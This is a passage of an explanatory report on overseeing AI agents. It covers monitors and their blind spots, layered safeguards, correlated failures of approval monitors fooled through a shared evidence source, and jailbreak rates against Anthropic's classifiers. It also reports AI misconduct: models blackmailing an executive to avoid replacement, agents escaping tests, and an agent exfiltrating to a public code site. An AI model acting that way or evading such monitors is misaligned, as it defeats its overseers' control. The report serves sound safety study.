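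The problem can be worse when a model checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. Models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier output than when someone presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Moving the record to a new conversation is fairly easy and largely avoids the bias. The tasks were short, however, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

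### Who checks the checker?

If one AI audits another, something has to audit the auditor, and so on. Shark calls this the infinite regress problem in *AI auditing AI*. Human supervisors need supervisors too, but institutions stop the regress with spot checks, outside audits and courts, though these are imperfect.

A company can do the same by having people review a random sample of what the monitor passed. If they check 300 actions and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed actions break the rule. This sampling is useful for detecting common failures but not rare ones. In the earlier example, the office agent took 10,000 actions and its monitor missed two violations. A random sample of 300 from the 9,882 actions it passed would have about a 6% chance of including either violation.

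Reviewers can improve these odds by checking the claims most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to take claims that two models had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On a set of simple factual statements, the top 10% of the ranking contained 78% of the shared errors. The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of material, so a company would need labelled examples from its own work.

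The chain can also end at a checker simple enough for people to verify. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and ordinary software can detect the contradiction without doing arithmetic. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. The check can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller".

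Developers also test monitors on staged misconduct, where they already know the right answer. But according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about these tests for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. A company can therefore check its monitor without relying on another monitor, but everyone else still has to take the company's word for the results.

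### Trusting the monitor too much

A manager who sees no flags for three months may conclude that nothing is wrong and stop looking. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) warned early on that tools for governing AI could create "a false sense of confidence" unless someone evaluated the tools. Part of the cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

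Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with less practice, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves plans because they are fluent and easy to skim. If the developer trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to produce more fluent plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

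One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise as it works. They propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and treating any misses as a signal for a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and auditors could re-examine old decisions. Planted errors seem especially useful because they can reveal fatigue that reviewers don't notice in themselves. The paper doesn't test any of these measures.

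Over-trust is also a problem for those who want to keep responsibility with people, because giving people sole responsibility is risky if supervising machines makes them worse at supervising. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective human oversight is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail. The best version of the case therefore has people set limits, investigate samples and decide whether work may restart, all of which they can do at human speed, instead of approving every action.

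### Privacy

A monitor that reads an agent's sessions also reads what people wrote to the agent. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment. A monitor looking for leaks of customer data will process that request too, and if it flags the session, a colleague may read the request. The same can happen to emails the agent opens from customers, who may not know that the monitor exists.

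Mitchell and colleagues raise a related concern about monitoring the reviewers. A company could track how quickly reviewers approve actions and how often they disagree with the agent, to check whether they are still paying attention. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to judge their performance. Reviewers might then reject a few harmless actions just to look careful. The paper leaves open how to balance these risks against the benefits.

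Most of the available safeguards are general. The GDPR's principles require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, use it only for compatible purposes and delete it when they no longer need it. Applied to monitoring, these principles would support keeping session records out of performance reviews and limiting who can open a flagged conversation. Monitoring can also be designed to store less data. The path rule about customer records, for example, needs only a stored flag that the agent has read them, not the text of the session. But Kaye and Dixon warn that data protection rules fit some advanced AI settings poorly, and that nobody yet knows what should replace them.

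Some remedies for weak monitors make the privacy problem worse. Under random sampling, people read sessions in which nobody did anything wrong. Passi and Singh want organisations to preserve records for investigators, but privacy is a reason to delete records early. A company could reduce the conflict by removing names before review and by keeping the log of actions longer than the conversations. Investigators would then lose some evidence, because a deleted conversation may contain the instruction that explains the agent's action.

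## The case for combining rules, monitors and people in layers

A third group accepts much of both arguments. Written rules go unenforced, monitors miss things and human reviewers get tired, but they may not all fail in the same cases. So an organisation should use all three and expect each to fail sometimes, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

The usual picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, who compared safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it, each slice has holes that open and close at random, and harm happens only when the holes line up. Randomness is a reasonable assumption about mistakes in a hospital, but a worse one about AI agents. An agent whose upload fails may try other routes until one works, and an attacker looks for gaps on purpose. Layers that would rarely fail together by chance may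 do so more often when an agent or attacker is searching for a way through.

Developers largely accept the case for layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls reading models' reasoning "not a silver bullet" and recommends it as one layer among several.

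UK AISI takes a similar position in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the report that its expert interviews come from. In a summary, Taylor advises developers to test models before release, monitor both their reasoning and their actions, and read the models' internal activations, so that one method can catch what another misses. Taylor adds that existing techniques could probably have prevented some past failures of oversight if developers had used them.

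### What each layer has to add

A second layer complements the first only if it catches some of what the first one misses. For two layers that can each stop a breach:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

To estimate what share of breaches will get past two layers, a company has to know how often the second layer misses breaches that the first has already missed. That rate can be much higher than the second layer's miss rate across all breaches, which the company may already know. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of all breaches adds nothing if the 5% it misses include every breach the first layer misses.

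By this test, reading an agent's reasoning and watching its actions should complement each other well. The Frontier Model Forum expects reading the reasoning to be most useful for detecting harms that take complex thought, because current models can't reason at length without writing it down. It expects this method to miss harms that need little thought. If the office agent attaches the wrong file to an email, its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious, but a record of the email would include the file. If the agent instead plans to release a customer list in small pieces, each email may look harmless, and only the reasoning may reveal the plan.

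Restrictions on what an agent can access also need a second layer. Developers tightened their restrictions after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people can't contain agents they can't see.

### Three layers in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's agents would commit 1,000 breaches a year if nothing stopped them. A written rule prevents 80%, which leaves 200. A monitor flags 180 of those and misses 20. A human reviewer misjudges 30% of the breaches they look at.

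If the reviewer sees only the flagged cases and has the final decision, they wrongly dismiss 54 of the 180. With the 20 that the monitor never flagged, 74 breaches succeed:

0.20 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 7.4%

Now suppose the reviewer checks every case without seeing the monitor's verdict, and either of them can stop the action. If their errors are independent, only six breaches succeed:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.6%

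But if the reviewer also misses everything the monitor misses, all 20 of those breaches succeed, which is 2%.

| Arrangement | Successful breaches per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Written rule only | 200 |
| Rule, plus a monitor that blocks whatever it flags | 20 |
| Rule and monitor, plus a reviewer who decides flagged cases | 74 |
| Rule and monitor, plus an independent reviewer of every case | 6 |
| The same, but the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses | 20 |

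A reviewer who sees only what the monitor flags can't catch what it missed, so even a perfect reviewer would leave the 20 unflagged breaches. In this example, giving the reviewer the final decision prevents fewer breaches than blocking everything the monitor flags, because the reviewer releases 54 real breaches. A reviewer is still useful because most flags may be false alarms, and someone has to let the harmless actions through to make the monitor more tolerable to work with.

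Correlated failures can remove most or all of the benefit of an extra layer. Dung and Mai give an extreme example in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten still fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

Independent review of every case is expensive and blocks more harmless work. If the monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and the reviewer independently stops 2%, together they stop about 3%. Reading a random sample of the unflagged cases would cost less but miss most rare breaches. For most companies, then, a second check of every case would probably have to be software.

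The example probably overstates the benefit of the written rule. A rule mostly stops people and agents who understand it and mean to comply, so the remaining breaches may be harder to detect. If the monitor missed 30% of them instead of 10%, 60 breaches would get past both the rule and the monitor rather than 20.

### Why layers fail together

Layers can fail together when their models come from the same family, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of this in software security, where the same model may write the code, review it and test it.

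The layers' reliance on the same evidence may matter more. If the office agent's upload never reaches the log, the monitor, the reviewer and next year's auditor will all miss it, however different they are.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measured this effect in AI monitors that decided whether to approve a payment. The test used twelve small models from four families, and each model read one of three separate sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own file on the supplier. Every attack that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraud came through one source and affected only the monitors that read it. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern. Zanolini concludes that three monitors reading the same document should count as one. Yet almost all the published designs that Zanolini reviewed give every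 monitor the agent's whole trajectory.

Layers can also weaken together when they share a manager, even if nothing technical connects them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it. Under the same target, a manager might cut the hours for reading samples and make the monitor less sensitive so that it causes fewer interruptions.

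AI systems may also help to build the layers that monitor them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this objection to a Google DeepMind argument that relied partly on ordinary human oversight. If AI systems contribute to the monitors, evaluations and logging, an error or a deliberate weakness in that work could affect every later check.

### Making failures less correlated

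The payment experiment suggests giving monitors different sources of evidence before adding more models. Zanolini compared counting the monitors' votes with a rule that approved a payment only if the approving monitors had used at least two different sources. On new data, the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and gave the same protection against fraud.

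Separate sources helped less against attacks that tried to get correct payments refused. Misleading text could make small models from every family refuse, whichever source they read. Three leading closed models ignored such text in all but one case, so model quality matters here.

Zanolini also gives a condition for when a perfect approval rule can exist. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any group that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any group that an attack can fool into refusing a correct payment. A rule that stops every fraud and allows every correct payment is possible only if, for every such A and R:

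A ∪ R ≠ M

Suppose A and R together include every monitor. If an attack makes the monitors in R refuse a correct payment, the only approvals left come from monitors in A. A fraud could produce the same approvals, so no rule can distinguish the correct payment from the fraud.

The twelve small models failed this test because, under one attack, only those reading a single source still approved a correct payment. With the addition of a simple rule engine, which compares fields in the records and which persuasive text cannot influence, the system passed the test for every attack in the study. This is good evidence for combining AI monitors with ordinary software, but only for actions that a monitor can check against independent records. The study also assumes that the original request is legitimate, so a payment that a deceived employee properly requested would pass every check. A written rule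 requiring a second employee to approve new suppliers could catch some of these payments.

Independence can also disappear during training. If a developer trains a model until its reasoning satisfies a monitor, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving better, and then every monitor that reads the reasoning becomes less useful. *Loss of Oversight* therefore recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. According to Taylor's summary, those sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training.

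Knowing in advance which layers share weaknesses would help. Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of making models safe, mostly through training, by judging each against seven conditions that might defeat it. Three of the cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails differently to a more reliable one that fails in the usual way. The ratings are their own judgements, and they did not assess monitoring. Taylor lists the question of which monitors share weaknesses among the research most worth doing.

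### Relying on the other layers

The strongest objection to layers is that they change how people behave. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made this argument about nuclear sites that were hiring more guards after the September 11 attacks. Each guard may become less careful because others are watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. With AI, engineers might likewise accept a weaker monitor because a person reviews the cases, while the reviewer skims them because the monitor has already checked them. A manager might then give the agent the whole customer database because two checks are in place.

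In the invented example, the independent reviewer reduced successful breaches from 20 to six. If relying on the monitor doubled the reviewer's error rate to 60%, 12 would succeed, which is still fewer than 20. But if the engineers also let the monitor's miss rate rise to 30%, 36 would succeed, more than with the original monitor and no reviewer.

Experiments on inspection work show that reviewers do rely somewhat on automated checks. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot was right for most of the session and then missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3. The second group still uncovered almost all of each board and rated their effort as high, so a company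 that only tracked how long reviewers spent on each case could easily miss the problem.

Still, the people in that study found about two-thirds of what the robot had missed. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two further experiments, in which people searched images for rare targets as radiologists do. Second inspectors who could see the first person's marks spent less time searching, while those who couldn't showed no sign of reduced effort. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than individuals, although they also raised more false alarms in the experiment without visible marks. These were short laboratory tasks, and someone who reviews an agent for months may come to rely on the monitor much more.

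Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that reliance on other layers is a reason to design layers carefully, but doesn't prove that extra layers fail. The result depends on the strength of this effect. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The whole force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and falls to zero with six. If each extra guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 5% of its current value, five guards together are about 99% effective. There was no public data to show which model was more accurate.

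Bunn proposed testing guards with mock attacks, designed by people outside the guard force because guards are unlikely to suspect themselves of shirking. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A company could use the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose in the same way, as long as it tested its monitor and its reviewers separately. Testing only the combined system would be cheaper, but if the monitor worked well, the company might not notice that the reviewers had stopped looking.

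## Do written policies change behaviour on their own?

The best way to find out whether a written policy changes behaviour would be to give it to only some of a group of similar people, companies or AI agents, and observe what they all do. Hardly any study of AI policy does this. Most ask people about their own conduct or count the documents that companies publish. Such studies can show that compliance was incomplete, but not how much the policy changed behaviour.

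### Software developers and office staff

The cleanest experiment on this question, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), predates today's AI systems. It tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to copy the company's source code to a personal drive to work on it at home.

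The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. In the example, 41 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to stay late at the office instead, as did 47 of the 56 who hadn't.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. In situations like that one, most people chose the safe option anyway, so the code had little to improve. The groups were so small that the researchers could reliably detect only effects of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also read an appeal to ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one rather than with no code. Participants only stated what they would do, at a fictional company that couldn't fire them. McNamara and colleagues also note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when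 people had a code, while others found no effect.

In one situation, the choice was whether to write software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's did for diesel emissions. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, and students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing. Perhaps a memorable example of the consequences deters people better than a list of principles, but students who remember such scandals may already care more about ethics.

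A much larger survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), seems at first to show that policies backfire. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). About half of those who use AI at work said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. The share was 67% where the employer had banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among staff who didn't know whether they had a policy, and 33% where there was no policy.

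KPMG takes this as a sign that bans may be ineffective, but the figures cover only staff who use AI, so they leave out everyone who obeys a ban by not using it. Suppose one company bans AI, and 90 of its 100 employees stop using it while seven of the other ten upload company data. A second company has no policy, and 60 of its 100 employees use AI, of whom 20 upload company data. The company with the ban has a higher upload rate among AI users (70% compared with 33%), even though fewer of its employees upload data (seven compared with 20).

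The pattern may have other explanations. Companies with the most sensitive data may be the most likely to write a policy, and staff who have read a policy may be better able to recognise a breach and so admit to one. The survey was anonymous, but people may still have understated what they did.

The same survey contains some evidence that bans do stop people. Of the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that their employer hadn't approved the tools. They make up just under 4% of all employees. Almost one in five didn't know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 56% of AI users had used a tool at work without knowing whether the rules permitted it. Some apparent defiance is therefore probably ignorance of the rules, which better training could reduce.

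### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

Companies are easier to study than staff in one respect, because a law can require them to publish evidence. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. These employers must commission an independent audit of the tool for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

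For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. In October and November 2023, they checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 5% had a visible audit and 4% had a visible notice.

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so two employers can use the same software while only one needs an audit. An employer with no visible documents might have no such tool, or might email its notice to applicants, and the students did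 not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

Some employers may also have had a reason to hide their results. The audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help someone sue.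 An employer that doesn't publish for a year faces at most $547,500 in fines for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Visible compliance was still rare a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit report they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

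Enforcement was too weak to change employers' calculations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that it received two in two years. The Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that applicants often don't know when an AI tool has screened them, so they don't know to complain. Those who did know might not have got through, since only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right department.

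The published audits got little scrutiny either. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that a city review of 32 companies found very few problems, while the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review didn't cover employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for a firm that sells such audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

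The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to create a process for finding breaches nobody had complained about. Those were probably the recommendations most likely to uncover hidden violations.

New York's experience is therefore evidence about a written duty with very little enforcement. It doesn't show what would happen if employers expected to pay the fines. The department has since become more aggressive and gained staff and funding, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), so a later count of audits could be quite different.

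### Promises to the White House, and safety frameworks

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report their limitations, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The commitments came with no penalties and no arrangement for checking compliance.

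*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if the researchers could find public evidence for it from the company itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Companies did best on promises that also served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is useful marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none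 scored above 66.7%.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some high scores also mean little, because companies whose models produce no sound or images got full marks for labelling such content. The wording of the commitments made scoring difficult too, and two researchers working separately with a detailed scoring guide agreed on only 76% of the points. Such wording leaves a company plenty of room to decide that it has kept its promise.

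Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. High scores may therefore reflect the kind of company that signs early more than the effect of signing.

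A company can also change a promise to avoid breaking it. Competition has led two frontier developers to loosen their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Anthropic had made a firm commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a more conditional one. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

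That argument may well be right, and a company that revised its framework openly is easier to criticise than one that quietly ignored it. But if a company can loosen its own framework in response to competition, the framework is least dependable when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. These changes to the written commitments don't show how carefully either company tested or protected any particular model.

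### Instructions to AI agents

The effect of a written rule should be easier to measure in an AI agent, because researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without the rule. Many tests leave out the run without the rule. The airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested had the written policy throughout, so its many violations don't show how much worse it would have done without one.

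In its 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company. A model might learn that the company was about to replace it, and it had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Many of the models did so. When the researchers added direct instructions against this kind of behaviour, blackmail became much less common but did not stop. The situation was artificial and left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and newer models may behave better. Still, the result suggests that a written instruction can substantially change a model's behaviour without being reliable enough for cases where a single breach would be serious.

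Pressure can come from much more ordinary problems, such as the failed save that led Claude to try a public code-sharing site. An office agent told to send finance a report and to keep customer data inside the company can easily do both when the shared drive works, but the two instructions conflict when it fails. A company that tests its agent only when everything works will probably overestimate how well the agent follows the rules, so it should also test what the agent does when the permitted route is blocked.

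### Where a written duty did change conduct

Even New York's hiring law had some effect. In *Null Compliance*, one employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers also avoided the tools, although nobody was enforcing the law. The possibility of a fine or bad publicity may have been enough to deter them.

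The law's supporters wanted employers to choose fairer tools, but these employers went back to human screening, which the law doesn't require anyone to audit for bias. The studies of published audits would miss this change, because an employer that gives up the tool has no audit to publish. A count of audits therefore understates the law's effect on behaviour, though nobody knows by how much.

The same city department has had more success enforcing other laws, including the Just Cause Law, which restricts when fast-food chains can dismiss workers. According to a 2025 city report, summarised in a post on 100 Percent Bronx (2025), enforcement helped workers raise problems and deal with emergencies at home without fear of retaliation. The evidence is qualitative, comes from the department's own cases, and was presented in support of similar protection across the city. This is reasonable evidence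 that enforcement helped the workers in those cases, but it does not measure how employers in general behaved.

The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Levine Unveils 2026 Edition of the Employer Violations Dashboard* (2026) records a $38.9 million settlement that required Starbucks to pay restitution and penalties for violating another law, the Fair Workweek Law, which regulates work schedules. More than 15,000 workers were affected. A settlement that large gives other employers a reason to comply, but it doesn't prove that they did.

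The department probably does so much better with these laws than with the hiring law partly because the people harmed by a breach can see it. A worker who loses a job or a shift knows straight away and can complain, but a job applicant gets the same rejection whether a person or a program wrote it. Most harm from AI agents looks more like the applicant's case, since a customer cannot see an office agent uploading their details. A system that relies on complaints will therefore tend to work badly for AI, however large the fines.

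Requiring organisations to report on themselves is one alternative, but it leaves a similar gap. New York City's agencies must disclose the algorithmic tools they use, and the city's 2026 report listed a record number. But state auditors criticised the city for relying on what agencies chose to report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The requirement produces disclosures, but the city can't tell from them how many tools are missing.

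### What automated pollution readings revealed in China

China's air-pollution records provide a rare chance to see how much officials can hide when they report on themselves. The central government judged local officials partly on air quality, using readings that those officials collected and submitted without outside checks. They could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it readings in real time, with deadlines of January 2013 for one group of cities and January 2014 for a second.

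In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) studied reports of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, from 654 stations in 123 of these cities. Each city switched to automated monitoring on a particular day, so they could compare its readings just before and just after. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average after the switch, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump at the same time, so the increase probably occurred because the old reports had been too low, not because the air had become dirtier.

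Greenstone and colleagues made separate estimates for 74 cities and found statistically significant underreporting of air pollution in 33 of them. It tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where accurate figures would have looked worst.

The comparison is useful because the instruments and the method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, but some of the rules around them changed. China tightened its air-quality standard in 2012, and the new system required readings from at least 20 hours a day instead of 12. A national standard is unlikely to explain jumps that happened on different days in different cities. The stricter hours requirement could explain part of the increase, but mainly because it made one form of cheating harder. Cities also had some choice over when to switch and might have picked a season with cleaner air to disguise the jump, so the researchers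 separately analysed cities that switched on the deadline.

Automating the pollution readings gave the government better information and may also have changed how residents behaved. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, but the government was also informing people about pollution at the time, so the new readings may not explain the whole rise. Better measurement helps to reduce harm only if someone acts on it, and there is no sign that automation cleaned the air straight away, since the satellite data showed no sudden change in either direction.

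The closest parallel in AI is a company that reports its own incidents to a regulator. Like the local officials, it holds the evidence and looks worse if it hands everything over. If agents' logs went directly to an outside body, that body would probably learn of more breaches than companies now report, even if the agents behaved exactly as before. A rise in reported incidents when monitoring begins would therefore not prove that AI systems had become more dangerous. The 35% figure can't be applied to AI, because nobody has a comparable estimate of how many AI incidents go unreported.

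Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A PM10 instrument measures a physical quantity, while an AI monitor has to judge whether an email broke a rule, and it will get some cases wrong. Researchers could check China's readings against satellites, but they have no independent record of what companies' agents do. An AI agent that detects a monitor might also behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring air.

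Automation also did not permanently remove the incentive to cheat. A 2016 reform put specialist firms in charge of the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that local governments then obtained more favourable readings by offering these firms public contracts. An AI company that chooses and pays its own outside monitor could create the same conflict of interest, even if the monitoring software works perfectly.

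## How well do automated monitors detect misconduct?

An automated monitor's error rate depends on its type, the information it reads and the kind of violation. The automated check in Claude Code, for example, missed about 6% of violations in one test and 81% in another. Much of the best evidence concerns users who ask a chatbot for something dangerous, which is a different problem from detecting an agent that breaks a rule while doing its job.

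### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a list of rules that ordinary software compares with each log entry or proposed action. A rule might flag every email to an outside address, or every command that deletes files. This kind of monitor checks only structured details, such as the tool's name and the recipient. It costs almost nothing to run. It works well when a violation has a recognisable form, but badly when the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user wanted.

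In Claude Code, users can write rules for which actions skip the AI check. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules broad enough to allow nearly any command. Claude Code sets these broad rules aside when the AI check is on, because otherwise the riskiest commands would skip it. People who write rules to stop interruptions will tend to write loose ones, so a company should review what its rules allow as well as what they block.

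### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, in this case allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop users from getting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Claude. Anthropic writes a "constitution", which sets out in plain language what Claude may help with (college chemistry homework, for example) and what it may not. Anthropic then generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier read the user's message and another read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

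Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. That version also added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the question because an answer can look harmless without it. That change alone raised the system's compute use by half. To reduce this, the researchers added a first classifier that uses less compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which reads numbers that Claude has already computed.

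| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a rebuilt version of the old design, which has a lower refusal rate than the original. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final design's probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

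The savings are clear, but the evidence on security is less certain. In about 198,000 attempts against the final design, testers found one "serious weakness", meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 28 per million, so the final design may be no more secure than the others. These figures are not miss rates, because most attempts would have failed for other reasons. A determined attacker also needs to succeed only once. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final design. Expert testers outside the reward programme found such methods against the design that runs a low-compute classifier first, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

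### Probes on a model's internal activity

To build a probe, researchers run the model on conversations they have labelled harmful or harmless, record its activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score:

p = σ(w · x + b)

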